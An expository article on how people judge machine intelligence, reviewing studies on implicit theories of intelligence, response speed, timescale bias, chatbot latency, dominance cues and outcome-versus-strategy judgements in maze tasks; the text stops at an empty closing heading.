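# How people's criteria for intelligence shape their judgements of machines

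## What are people doing when they call a machine intelligent?

To attribute intelligence to something is to judge that it is intelligent. People make such judgements about colleagues, children and dogs, and now about software. Whether someone calls a machine intelligent does not determine whether it is. Psychologists, interface designers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study how people arrive at these judgements, partly because what people believe a machine can do affects how far they trust it and what they hand over to it.

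People infer intelligence from signs because they can't observe it directly. An interviewer, for example, infers it when a candidate answers promptly and speaks well. People have learned many such signs by dealing with one another, and they may read them the same way when a machine answers quickly, beats a champion or talks fluently. But the machine may produce these signs in a quite different way, and then the inference can fail. Human impressions have had a place in the subject from early on. The test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 depends on whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a human's.

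### Three questions about a navigation app

A phone's navigation app computes a route, announces each turn, and finds a new route within seconds if the driver misses one. When asked whether the app is intelligent, people tend to treat three questions as one. The first is what intelligence is, which calls for a definition, and researchers have proposed dozens, some of them mathematical. The second is whether the app has it, which calls for a definition plus facts about what the app can do and how. The third is what leads a driver to call the app clever or stupid. This last question is about the driver, and a psychologist can investigate it without having settled what intelligence is.

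The psychologist Robert Sternberg writes in *The Concept of Intelligence* (2000) that everyone has a conception of intelligence, but no one knows for certain what it is. He thinks these conceptions are still worth studying because people act on them. Interviewers use them to decide whom to hire, and parents use them to decide when a child is ready for a task.

A criterion for intelligence is what a person thinks something must have or do to count as intelligent. A cue is an observable sign from which people infer intelligence, whether or not they would name it as a criterion. Our driver's criterion may be that something must understand where it is going. But the cues that impress her may be the calm voice and the prompt new route, and she might mention neither if asked to define intelligence.

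A cue is worth relying on when it is diagnostic, that is, much likelier if the quality is present than if it is absent. The rule for updating odds makes this exact:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (probability of the sign if the quality is present ÷ probability of the sign if it is absent)

Suppose that a passenger who knows the town gives directions without hesitating nine times in ten, and one who does not know it does so three times in ten. The ratio is 3, so a driver who began with even odds that her passenger knows the way should move to three to one after hearing confident directions. The app's voice is equally steady whether its map is a week old or five years old, so the ratio is 1 and the steadiness should not change her estimate of whether the map is current. If she applies the factor of three to the app, she is using a rule that has worked well for years with passengers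 but does not hold for the app.

She overestimates the app if she follows it towards a flooded road because it "must know", when it has no information about the water. Her passenger underestimates it if he says that it merely looks the answer up, since it has to work out the route from the roads and junctions on the map. Both errors are fairly easy to establish because they concern particular abilities that anyone can check. It is harder to show that someone is mistaken about intelligence itself, because that requires a definition they would accept.

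Experimenters mostly measure perceived intelligence, the rating that people give a system, usually on a questionnaire scale. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a paper on trust in an AI assistant, describes it as whether a system appears knowledgeable and cognitively capable, and distinguishes it from anthropomorphism, the attribution of personlike characteristics, motives or intentions. The two often rise together, but a driver can think her navigation app is highly capable without supposing that it wants her to arrive on time.

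### What people list when asked about an intelligent person

Most of what psychologists know about everyday conceptions of intelligence comes from studies of people judging people. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, distinguishes explicit theories from implicit ones. Scientists construct explicit theories, such as those behind IQ tests, and base them on, or at least test them against, data from people performing mental tasks. An implicit theory of intelligence is the set of everyday, often unstated beliefs that a person already holds about what intelligence is, so a researcher has to discover it rather than invent it. The two kinds are not fully separate, because explicit theories derive partly from scientists' own everyday notions.

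The best-known attempt to draw out people's implicit theories of intelligence is a study by Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein (1981). *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, a technical report on the work (Sternberg, 1980), describes three steps. The researchers first asked people who were studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours characteristic of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and laypeople (excluding students) then rated the behaviours for, among other things, how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. Finally, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and rated how intelligent each one was.

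To find the structure in the ratings the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. Three factors emerged for laypeople:

- practical problem-solving ability (reasons logically and well, sees all aspects of a problem);
- verbal ability (speaks clearly and articulately, converses well);
- social competence (accepts others for what they are, admits mistakes).

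The experts' factors were similar. Social competence is perhaps the most surprising factor, since conventional intelligence tests mostly leave it out. Verbal ability may be the factor that needs the most care when judging machines, because a manufacturer can add clear, articulate speech to a navigation app as a separate component, and the speech then gives no evidence about how well the app reasons.

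In the 1985 paper, Sternberg repeated the exercise with different people and methods. He first collected lists of behaviours from 97 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics and from 17 New Haven residents who had answered a newspaper advertisement. He kept every behaviour that at least two people in a group had listed, which left 156 for the laypeople. A larger second group of 285 professors and 30 laypeople then rated the behaviours from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of an ideally intelligent person) to 9 (extremely characteristic). Agreement within each group was high, although the professors tended to emphasise abilities needed in their own disciplines. Philosophers stressed the ability to follow complex arguments and find subtle mistakes in them, and physicists stressed precise mathematical thinking.

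Forty Yale students then sorted the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated highest into piles of those likely to occur together in one person. The students did not know that all 40 were meant to indicate intelligence. Their piles yielded three dimensions, each with two poles. The poles of the strongest dimension were practical problem solving and verbal ability, which matches the earlier result well. Sternberg also sees social competence in a pole he labels intellectual balance and integration. That match is looser, because most of the behaviours there concern grasping and connecting ideas, and the clearest social item is "listens to all sides of an issue". "Thinks quickly" also appeared, grouped with mathematical ability and a high IQ under the label "fluid thought".

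People also use these theories when they judge others. Forty New Haven adults read 54 short letters of recommendation for invented candidates and rated each candidate's intelligence. One letter described Doris as someone who was motivated by goals, questioned societal norms, thought quickly, was not materialistic and was totally absorbed in study. Sternberg predicted each rating by averaging the ratings that laypeople had earlier given to the behaviours in the letter. His predictions correlated strongly with the readers' ratings (.89, where 1 would be a perfect match). But the letters put the behaviours into words, which nobody does for a driver listening to an app. The experiment therefore shows that people apply their stated criteria when someone has already described the evidence in those terms.

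Sternberg considered whether people's conceptions of intelligence might be wrong. He had 30 adults rate themselves on the listed behaviours, computed how closely each resembled the laypeople's ideal, and compared the resemblance with scores on a nonverbal intelligence test. The correlation was .48, close to the .52 that the 1981 study had found with a verbal test. Everyday conceptions therefore reflect something that the tests also measure. He conceded that the everyday and the scientific theories could both be wrong, since the scientific theories grew partly out of the everyday ones. The check also covered only people, so it doesn't show whether a machine with the same outward behaviours would have the abilities that go with them in people.

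The samples were small and American, and Sternberg warned that quite different prototypes exist in other cultures. In a more recent American study, *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 adults aged 18 to 32 to say in their own words what "being intelligent" meant to them. Knowledge came up in 49% of answers, several facets or kinds of intelligence in 30%, and mastery, meaning depth of ability or expertise, in 29%. Only about 5% mentioned the ease with which someone retrieves a memory or performs a task. The coding scheme had no category for speed, so the results don't show how many people had quickness in mind. They do suggest that people's answers depend on how they are asked. People asked for a definition tend to mention knowledge, while people who rate a ready-made list also endorse items they might never have volunteered.

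### What researchers say about language models

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and neighbouring fields. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and received 303 complete responses. It asked researchers which of 13 criteria were relevant to their use of the word "intelligence", and which of them were lacking in current systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The team drew the criteria from a well-known collection of about 70 definitions and from other literature.

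| Criterion offered | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
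| Interaction with environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Generalization here meant handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability meant making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. The navigation app would do badly by these definitions, since it does one job on one kind of map. The respondents were also doubtful about language models. Only 29% agreed that the current systems were intelligent, and more respondents considered ants intelligent than considered chatbots intelligent. These judgements apply only to the systems available that winter. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly academics working in Western countries, and were probably more interested in the topic than their colleagues.

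Neither speed nor dominance (influence or control gained by assertiveness, force or defeat of rivals) was on the list, so the survey cannot show whether researchers use either to judge a machine. Thirty-five respondents used a text box to add their own criteria, and recurrent themes included social and emotional traits and self-awareness. But leaving a criterion out of the text box is only weak evidence that a respondent doesn't use it. Some people were uncomfortable even with the ready-made options, including one who objected to the whole notion of intelligence and reported ticking some boxes "under duress".

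People who choose similar criteria for intelligence can still disagree about whether a machine is intelligent. Højer and colleagues found hardly any significant differences in the criteria that people at different career stages selected. Yet about 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers called current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. These groups may know different facts about the systems, have different standards for what counts as "reasoning", or respond to different things when they use a chatbot. A questionnaire about criteria cannot show which explanation is right. The team also acknowledges that a respondent may have no single notion of intelligence and may use the word differently for different entities.

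### Why asking people is not enough

*Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on AI-generated art, reviews direct evidence that people rely on poor cues when they judge whether a person or a machine made something. That question is related to, but different from, whether a machine is intelligent. Jakesch and colleagues found that people reading self-descriptions took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although language models easily produce both. Readers did this so regularly that their judgements could be predicted and exploited. Miller and colleagues similarly found that the features people took as signs of a real face were the ones that made AI-generated faces look real. The people who made the most errors were also the most confident, which is a reason to doubt people's own reports of their accuracy.

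Designers can deliberately add cues that make a machine seem intelligent. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designing humanlike systems, uses "cognitive cues" to mean behaviours that suggest internal deliberation and prompt people to attribute intelligence or thoughtfulness, even when no deliberation occurs. A navigation app, for example, could display "thinking about your route" for two seconds after it had finished computing. Few drivers would name such a message as a criterion of intelligence, but some might still rate the app higher for it, while others might rate it lower for being slow.

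Which of these happens is an empirical question that drivers' own definitions of intelligence cannot answer. An experimenter can hold the route fixed, show the message to one randomly chosen group of drivers and not to another, and ask both groups to rate the app's intelligence on a seven-point scale. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the message changed them, whatever the drivers believe about their own reasons. However, giving a rating does not commit drivers to acting on it, so a driver who rates the app as highly intelligent may still overrule it at the next junction.

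## Why does a fast answer seem intelligent, and when does speed count against a machine?

Speed is one of the easier cues to test, because an experimenter can change how long a machine takes without changing its answer. People also already have firm beliefs about speed. Laypeople in New Haven associated "thinks quickly", among other behaviours, with an intelligent person, and English speakers call a clever person quick-witted and a dull one slow. Sternberg (1984), in *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence*, called this belief "smart is fast" and criticised it.

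### Is smart fast?

In *Mental speed and levels of analysis*, a commentary printed with Sternberg's article, Jensen replied that the argument conflated two kinds of speed: the speed of the simplest mental operations, such as noticing a signal and reacting to it, and the speed of complex work, such as solving a hard reasoning problem. People who score higher on intelligence tests do react faster, on average, in very simple tasks. But on Raven's Progressive Matrices, where people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern, Jensen reported no correlation between a person's time per item and their score. Hard items took everyone longer. He called this combination of results the test-speed paradox and pointed out that Darwin and Einstein had a reputation as slow thinkers.

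In Jensen's explanation, a person can consciously work on only a little information at once, and that information fades quickly. Someone whose elementary operations are fast gets more of them done before the information is gone, and is therefore less likely to lose track of a problem with many parts. This speed helps people get hard problems right, but they may still take a long time to solve them.

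Estimates of the strength of this link vary. Jensen thought that reaction times on a few elementary tasks accounted for nearly half of the differences between people in general intelligence. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998), a later review, gives a lower figure for one well-known task, in which two lines flash up briefly and the participant says which is longer. The task measures how short a glimpse a person needs. Its correlation with IQ is about 0.4, which corresponds to 16% of the differences. The review also describes attempts to explain the link by the speed of nerves. One team found a correlation of about 0.4 between IQ and the speed of signals in a nerve of the arm, but a later attempt to repeat the result failed.

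A correlation of 0.4 makes speed a fairly weak sign. If speed and test scores both follow a bell curve, a person of above-average speed has about a 63% chance of an above-average score. In the rule for updating odds, that is a ratio of about 1.7, which turns even odds into 1.7 to one. This ratio applies to elementary speed, which takes laboratory equipment to measure. An interviewer instead sees how long a candidate takes over a difficult question, and on Jensen's evidence the ratio for that may be close to 1.

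The correlation also comes from comparing people with one another. A company can make its chatbot answer sooner by running it on more or better chips, without adding to its knowledge. A crowded server slows it down. Differences in waiting time between two machines, or for the same machine at different times, may therefore have nothing to do with their abilities.

The belief that smart is fast isn't universal either. Sternberg and Kaufman write that many cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed, and that people in some of them may distrust work done very quickly. The Yoruba of West Africa, for example, stress depth, which includes listening as well as talking, and seeing an issue in its full context. In Zimbabwe, a word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in dealings with others. But a study comparing Australian and Malay students found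 that the Malay students were the ones who valued speed, so the contrast isn't simply between the West and everyone else. All the experiments below that report where their participants came from used people in the United States or Britain, so their results may not apply in places where people think less of quick answers.

### More mind at a human pace

People also judge minds by how fast a body moves, and they tend to see more mind in things that move at about human speed than in faster or slower ones. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner called this tendency timescale bias and described four studies of it in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007).

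They first asked 240 students and passers-by to rate, by marking points on lines, how fast various familiar animals, plants and objects move and how much each appears to have a mind. The 22 items included rocks, vines, sloths, dogs, houseflies, hummingbirds and humans, and each participant rated about half of them. Participants tended to attribute less mind to an item the further they judged its speed to be from human speed. Among the animals, mind ratings rose with speed and then fell, and brain weight did not explain the pattern. But people have many other reasons to think that a dog has more of a mind than a housefly, so this result alone is weak evidence about the effect of speed.

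In the next study, sixty-three students watched nine short films of robots, moving shapes and plastic action figures, none of which they knew. Three films were slowed down, three ran at roughly the pace of a walking adult and three were sped up. After each film, the students rated how conscious the target seemed, how intentional its behaviour was, how much it thought about its action and how intelligent the behaviour looked. Morewedge and colleagues averaged the four ratings. The average was highest for targets moving at the human pace and especially low for the fastest ones. The researchers suggest that very fast movement may have made the targets look automated, and so incapable of thought, though they did not test that explanation. The fast films also lasted only 3 seconds on average, compared with 26 for the medium ones, so the participants had less to judge from.

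The third study used people instead of machines. Forty-nine students watched three pedestrians on a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one walking at about the normal speed of 1.35 metres per second, one at roughly half that speed or less, and one at about one and a half times the normal speed. The students rated the normal walker highest and, this time, the slowest walker lowest. The pattern also appeared when the researchers looked only at the first pedestrian each student saw, so it did not depend on comparing one walker with the next.

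In the last study, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street. The blob moved at the same speed in every version, but the people behind it moved at the blob's speed, a third of that speed, or more than three times that speed. Students rated the blob as having more of a mind when its speed matched that of the people. Because the blob itself never changed, neither the film's length nor difficulty following the blob's movements can explain the result. The finding suggests that observers compare a thing's speed with that of the humans around it. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and only just reached statistical significance.

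The clearest evidence about perceived intelligence comes from the study of human walkers. Three of its four ratings were "competent", "intelligent" and "smart", and the pattern remained when the researchers left out the fourth, which asked whether the person appeared to have a mind. In the studies of robots and of the blob, intelligence was one of four ratings, and the published results give only the average. For machines, the studies therefore support a claim about mind in a broader sense, not about intelligence in particular.

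Morewedge and colleagues think the bias exists because it is useful to guess the intentions of creatures we can catch, escape or imitate. Guessing is of little use with a rock, or with something that has already gone past. However, all four studies concerned movement. A delivery robot that crosses a room at walking pace may have planned its path in a millisecond or in a minute, and someone who only watches it move cannot tell which.

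### The pace of text on a screen

Chatbot answers usually appear a little at a time, as though someone were typing. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) varied the pace of this display. In the study, 297 people imagined they were writing a story or a business text with an AI tool. They read an opening passage, clicked a button and watched a continuation appear at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or in a scrambled or backwards order. The researchers had prepared all the continuations in advance and assigned the speeds at random, so the text was no better at one speed than at another.

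| Speed of display | Seems like a human | Quality of the text | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words per minute | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 600 words per minute | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 6,000 words per minute | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Participants found text displayed at slow and medium speeds more human-like than fast text, and they rated its quality highest at the medium speed. The small differences in trust between the three speeds could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that speed would not affect quality ratings, since it gives no information about the content of the text. Some participants nevertheless took speed as a sign of depth or accuracy, and one remarked that slow text gave the illusion of a computer using more power.

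This only partly resembles timescale bias. People rarely type faster than 120 words per minute, so even the slow display was faster than a typist, and the study did not test whether ratings would fall again at slower speeds. The medium speed was far faster than human typing but only somewhat faster than normal reading. Many participants said they read along as the words appeared, and they found the medium speed the most comfortable. Comfort may explain the quality ratings better than any impression that the tool had a mind. Zhou and colleagues did not ask how intelligent the tool seemed.

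### Slow people and slow algorithms

People interpret the wait before an answer differently depending on whether it comes from a person or a machine. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies with 1,928 participants in total for *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In a typical study, participants imagined being sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or a statistical algorithm before forecasting a product's sales. Some predictions were described as coming "immediately", or in similar words, and others "after a long pause". Participants then judged each prediction's accuracy without being able to check it.

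The study with the most participants, 486, gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Responding slowly raised the human colleague's ratings a great deal and lowered the algorithm's slightly. Both differences were statistically significant, and two earlier studies had found the same pattern, though with a smaller benefit for slow colleagues. In this study, participants also said how hard the task was. About 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. They believed that a slow prediction had taken more effort in both cases. Perceived effort went with higher accuracy ratings for the colleague but was unrelated to them for the algorithm, so it does not explain why participants rated the slow algorithm lower.

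If the effect of response time depends on how difficult people believe a task is, changing the difficulty should change that effect. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two studies of 100 people each. They told participants that some predictions were easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and that others were very difficult, because only one or two were. For the difficult predictions, participants judged slow answers more accurate than fast ones. For the easy predictions, they judged slow answers less accurate in one study and made no clear distinction in the other.

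This partly supports the explanation. The researchers conclude that difficulty mattered more than whether the source was human, but their results leave room for doubt. Slow answers still helped the human more than the algorithm after the researchers had set the difficulty, and for the algorithm taken by itself, response time had no significant effect in either study. The predictions were also difficult because there was little information, not because they required a lot of work. Someone who knows only one fact about a student may think for an hour without predicting the student's grades any better.

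The penalty for slow algorithms also affected people's choices. In one study, participants saw predictions for upcoming English football matches from a real forecasting model, with invented response times of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. Each participant picked three predictions and earned a small bonus for every one that came true. Of the 600 choices, 63.5% were of fast predictions, compared with the half or so expected if participants were indifferent to speed. In another study, participants were more inclined to drop a slow algorithm and ask a colleague, but a fast algorithm did no better than one whose speed they did not know. People seem to have penalised slowness rather than rewarded speed. The penalty grew with repetition. When each participant saw only slow or only fast predictions, the gap in ratings between the two groups rose from 0.44 points on the first prediction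 to 0.78 on the twelfth.

Some evidence suggests that people don't always prefer fast algorithms. In a supplementary study by Efendić and colleagues, participants who believed that the source had average expertise rated slow predictions as more accurate, whether they came from people or algorithms. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They had in mind algorithms that help with weighty decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole.

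### What counts as slow for a machine?

Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2020), suggest that people may apply different standards of speed to humans and machines. A reply that takes fifteen seconds may seem quick from a person but slow from a machine, and one that takes fifteen minutes may suggest careful thought in a person but a breakdown in a machine. On this view, Efendić and colleagues may have compared a person who seemed thoughtful with an algorithm that seemed stuck. To test this, an experimenter would first have to establish which delays people consider slow for each, and then compare how people judge humans and machines at those delays.

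Bonnefon and Rahwan's wider subject is the everyday theory that people think in two ways. In this theory, fast thinking is intuitive, effortless and something the thinker can't explain, while slow thinking is deliberate and follows explicit rules. Bonnefon and Rahwan stress that machines do not think fast and slow as humans do, and that, to their knowledge, nobody has systematically studied what this theory contains. They cite evidence that people use time and effort to draw conclusions about both humans and machines, but they only assume that the theory lies behind those conclusions.

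The theory of fast and slow thinking does not fit machines neatly. People have tended to trust machines more with tasks that seem to call for rules and calculation, which belong to slow thinking, than with tasks that seem to call for instinct, such as recognising a good joke. Yet they expect machines to calculate instantly. People take longer to follow rules step by step than to have a hunch, so the length of a pause helps to show whether someone is reasoning or guessing by instinct. A calculator follows rules and answers at once, so its speed is not a sign of intuition or carelessness.

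### Pauses in chatbots

Modern chatbots write, advise and brainstorm, which people may not see as mere calculation. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pause still counts against the machine. They gave 240 people in the United States a chatbot based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Some participants used it for creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others for advice, such as how to improve a reply to a friend. The chatbot began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then displayed the text at the same pace for everyone.

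Participants who waited 2 seconds for a chatbot's answers rated them as less thoughtful (5.76 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful than the 9-second group did. But the delay had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the information, or on whether they thought the answers showed a correct understanding of the task, which was probably the study's closest measure of perceived intelligence. The delay also did not change how often people prompted the chatbot or copied its text.

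Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 said they took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 said it made little or no difference. About one in seven suspected a poor connection or another technical problem, most often after the longest waits.

In Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, a press summary of the study, Tan says that timing "shapes how intelligence is perceived", but Tan and colleagues measured thoughtfulness and usefulness, not intelligence. The summary also describes the content as identical at every speed, but participants wrote their own prompts and the same model answered them live, so the answers differed from person to person. Random assignment still makes it unlikely that one group got much better answers than another.

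Lengthening the wait from about 2 seconds to about 12 lowered people's opinion of a football forecast, while lengthening it from 2 seconds to 9 raised their opinion of a chatbot's writing or advice. A single standard for how fast machines should be cannot explain both results. People may expect a machine to need longer for writing than for arithmetic, which would fit the explanation based on difficulty. However, participants rated accuracy and persuasiveness in one experiment and thoughtfulness and usefulness in the other, so the different questions may partly explain the opposite results.

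Many recent chatbots display a summary or transcript of their intermediate reasoning while the user waits. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that many people who saw such displays took the thinking time as effort on their behalf. Users of a chatbot designed to give emotional support felt that it was pausing to understand their needs. Users of one designed to give expert advice described a more mechanical process of working towards a good suggestion, and said they trusted it more. These self-reports help show what a pause can mean to someone, but they are weak evidence that the pause caused the trust.

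*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) measured behaviour instead. Participants made decisions with advice from an AI, and in one phase they knew they had relevant information that the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief display of it, and 81.7% when they saw an extensive one. Showing some reasoning raised agreement even where people had grounds to overrule the AI, but showing more added almost nothing. If people had been treating the amount of reasoning as a measure of effort, and effort as a measure of quality, the longer display should have persuaded them more often. Agreement also differs from a rating of intelligence, since a person may accept a machine's advice because checking it is too much trouble.

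### When speed raises a rating and when it lowers it

None of these experiments changed only how long a machine took to answer and then asked people to rate its intelligence. Any account of how speed affects perceived intelligence therefore relies on results for other ratings and some guesswork.

How people judge a fast answer probably depends a good deal on whether they already know it is right. A pupil who correctly solves a problem in one minute when the rest of the class takes ten seems brighter, because the problem was hard and the answer is known to be right. A machine that quickly gives a correct answer to a problem that seems hard should seem more intelligent for the same reason. This is the most natural reading of "smart is fast", but it remains untested here because the participants mostly judged answers they could not check.

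When people can't check an answer, they may use the time it took to guess how good it is. They then judge a slow answer more favourably if the task seems difficult. Efendić and colleagues tested this by labelling predictions easy or difficult, and found the effect for human and algorithmic sources taken together, though not clearly for algorithms alone. If a task seems easy for a machine, a delay counts against the machine, as several of their studies show for numerical predictions. The reason is less certain. The researchers wonder whether people assume that a slow algorithm has a bug. An experimenter could test this by giving participants a harmless reason for the delay, such as a busy network.

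Speed may also count against a machine by making its answer look automatic. The low ratings of the fastest robots and the lower thoughtfulness ratings of the 2-second chatbot fit this explanation, which also resembles the complaint that a chess computer wins only by checking enormous numbers of moves. But neither experiment varied how automatic the machine seemed while holding its speed constant, so the explanation is still a conjecture. If it is right, a fast, correct answer could make a machine seem both more able and less thoughtful, and a questionnaire that averaged the two ratings might show no effect of speed.

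## Why is the power to win or overpower taken as a sign of intelligence?

A fast machine often wins, and people treat winning as a sign of intelligence too. They also tend to see whoever takes charge of a group as competent, and some fear that a very intelligent machine would want to take charge of everyone. These are three separate inferences, from victory to intelligence, from assertive behaviour to competence, and from intelligence to a wish to dominate. In a chess club, the winner of the last tournament may have had easy opponents, the member who talks most about openings may be a weak player, and the strongest player may have no wish to run the club. Someone who combined the three inferences would expect all of these to be the same person.

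### Speaking up and seeming competent

Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people judge dominant members of a group. *Does dominant equal competent* (2009), a news item, describes their first experiment. Seventeen teams of four students competed for a $400 prize, with 45 minutes to design either a mock environmental charity or a commercial website. The students rated each teammate's competence and influence on the group. Those who behaved more dominantly came across as more competent.

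Design work has no right answers to check against, so the dominant students may have contributed more. The second experiment used maths problems, which do have right answers. According to PsyBlog, each group competed against another on camera. According to dvm360's *Speak up-or forever fall behind*, the problems came from old standardised tests, and observers picked the most outspoken members as the most competent even when those members had given wrong answers.

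Anderson reports in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest* that people in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63% of the time and those in the bottom quarter 36%, although the two groups were equally competent. An observer who hears a teammate answer should therefore raise the odds that the teammate is in the top quarter rather than the bottom by a factor of 63 ÷ 36, or 1.75. But the extra answers that come from dominance are not evidence of ability.

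The mistake is understandable, since people who know an answer are usually more willing to offer it than people who don't. But speaking up is a weaker sign of knowledge when some members of the group do it whether or not they are sure.

Influence can come from skill as well as assertiveness. Cheng (2013) defines social rank as influence over resources, conflicts and group decisions, and separates dominance from prestige, the respect people give to someone with valued skills. Both bring influence, but people do not much like those who get it through dominance. Ratings of influence alone, like those in the design experiment, cannot show whether a student had dominance or prestige. The maths experiment is stronger evidence because it compared perceived competence with correct answers.

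Anderson and Kilduff studied how people judge other people, so applying their result to machines is a conjecture. A chatbot that answers every question in the same confident tone might seem more competent because of it, as the outspoken students did. If so, its users would be mistaking a confident tone for competence. An experimenter could test this by changing only how assertively the chatbot words its answers.

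### Good plans and good luck

Winning looks like better evidence of intelligence than talking, since a loud player can still lose, but players also win by luck. An observer judging intelligence therefore has to decide how much credit to give for a good decision and how much for a good result. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) separated the two. They showed people short animated films of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze and asked them to rate the mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. The mouse knew the layout of the maze but not where the treat was, and squares it had not yet seen stayed dark.

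An efficient mouse uncovers many dark squares in few steps, but it may still find the treat late if the treat is in the last room. A lucky mouse runs straight to the right room without a good reason to choose it. The researchers produced this luck by giving the program that controlled the mouse correct information about the treat's location.

The program assigned a value to each step the mouse could take. A step was worth more if it brought the mouse closer to squares that might hide the treat, and the program also counted the value of later steps, at a discount. It then chose among the steps with these probabilities, where exp is the exponential function:

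probability of a step = exp(value of that step ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(value ÷ τ) over all available steps

The number τ sets how often the mouse strays from the best step. *Attributed Intelligence* (Kryven, 2018), a doctoral thesis on the same research, gives the example of four steps worth 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The mouse takes the best step about 96% of the time when τ is 0.1, and almost always when τ is 0.05. Because the researchers knew what every step was worth, they could identify good decisions that ended badly and bad decisions that ended well.

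Twelve people at the University of Waterloo watched the films first. They gave efficient mice almost the same rating whether they found the treat early (4.7) or late (4.6), and rated lucky mice lower (3.9). Thirty people recruited online were more divided. Two raters read their explanations of how they had decided. The raters agreed that 19 had judged the mouse's strategy and 8 had judged the outcome, and they could not place the other 3. A statistical grouping of the observers' ratings also produced a larger cluster of 19 and a smaller one, with these average ratings:

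| What the film showed | Strategy cluster | Outcome cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient search, treat found late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Efficient search, treat found early | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Inefficient search, treat found early by luck | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Efficient choice, film stopped before the end | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Inefficient choice, film stopped before the end | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Forgetful, nearly random search | 1.1 | 1.3 |

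The cluster of observers who judged by outcome gave the lucky mouse 4.9 and the efficient but unlucky one 3.3. When the film stopped early, they gave good and bad choices nearly the same middling rating, as if waiting to see what happened. One of them reported going by "how long it took for the rat to find the treat".

For her thesis, Kryven also asked 94 people to search mazes themselves before they rated replays of other people's searches. Going by their explanations, 55 judged by efficiency, 33 judged by outcome and 6 gave mixed answers. People who searched well distinguished more sharply between efficient and inefficient searches (a correlation of .54). This time even those who judged by outcome rated efficient searches highly whatever the result, although they still rated lucky, inefficient searches about as highly. Kryven suspects that the practice taught them to recognise a good search,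 but she had no comparison group without practice.

Kryven, Ullman and colleagues later reported three experiments in *Plans or Outcomes* (2021) in which people used both plans and outcomes to judge intelligence. The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes correlated with their tendency to stop and check a first impression, known as cognitive reflection. The researchers conclude that people judge the plan when they have enough context and mental capacity, and otherwise judge the outcome.

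This matters for machines that play better than the people watching them. Most adults can work out a sensible route through a small maze, but few can tell whether an odd-looking move by a champion chess program is brilliant or a blunder. They may have to judge mainly by who won. Kryven raises the possibility that people would follow the plan behind such a move as far as they could before giving up, but she did not test it. Her mazes also had no opponent, so her results show how people give credit for success in general, not for defeating a rival.

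Judging by outcome is often reasonable, because good planners succeed more often than bad ones. Suppose a strong player wins 60% of games against ordinary opponents and a weak player wins 40%. One win multiplies the odds that a player is strong by 1.5, and five wins in a row multiply them by about 7.6. People who watch a single game may overlook how weak that evidence is. In the computer-game experiment *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, participants attributed wins to the player's own qualities more than they attributed losses to them. The difference was about twice as large when they were judging someone else (1.07 standard deviations) as when they were judging themselves (0.54).

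### Winning without intelligence

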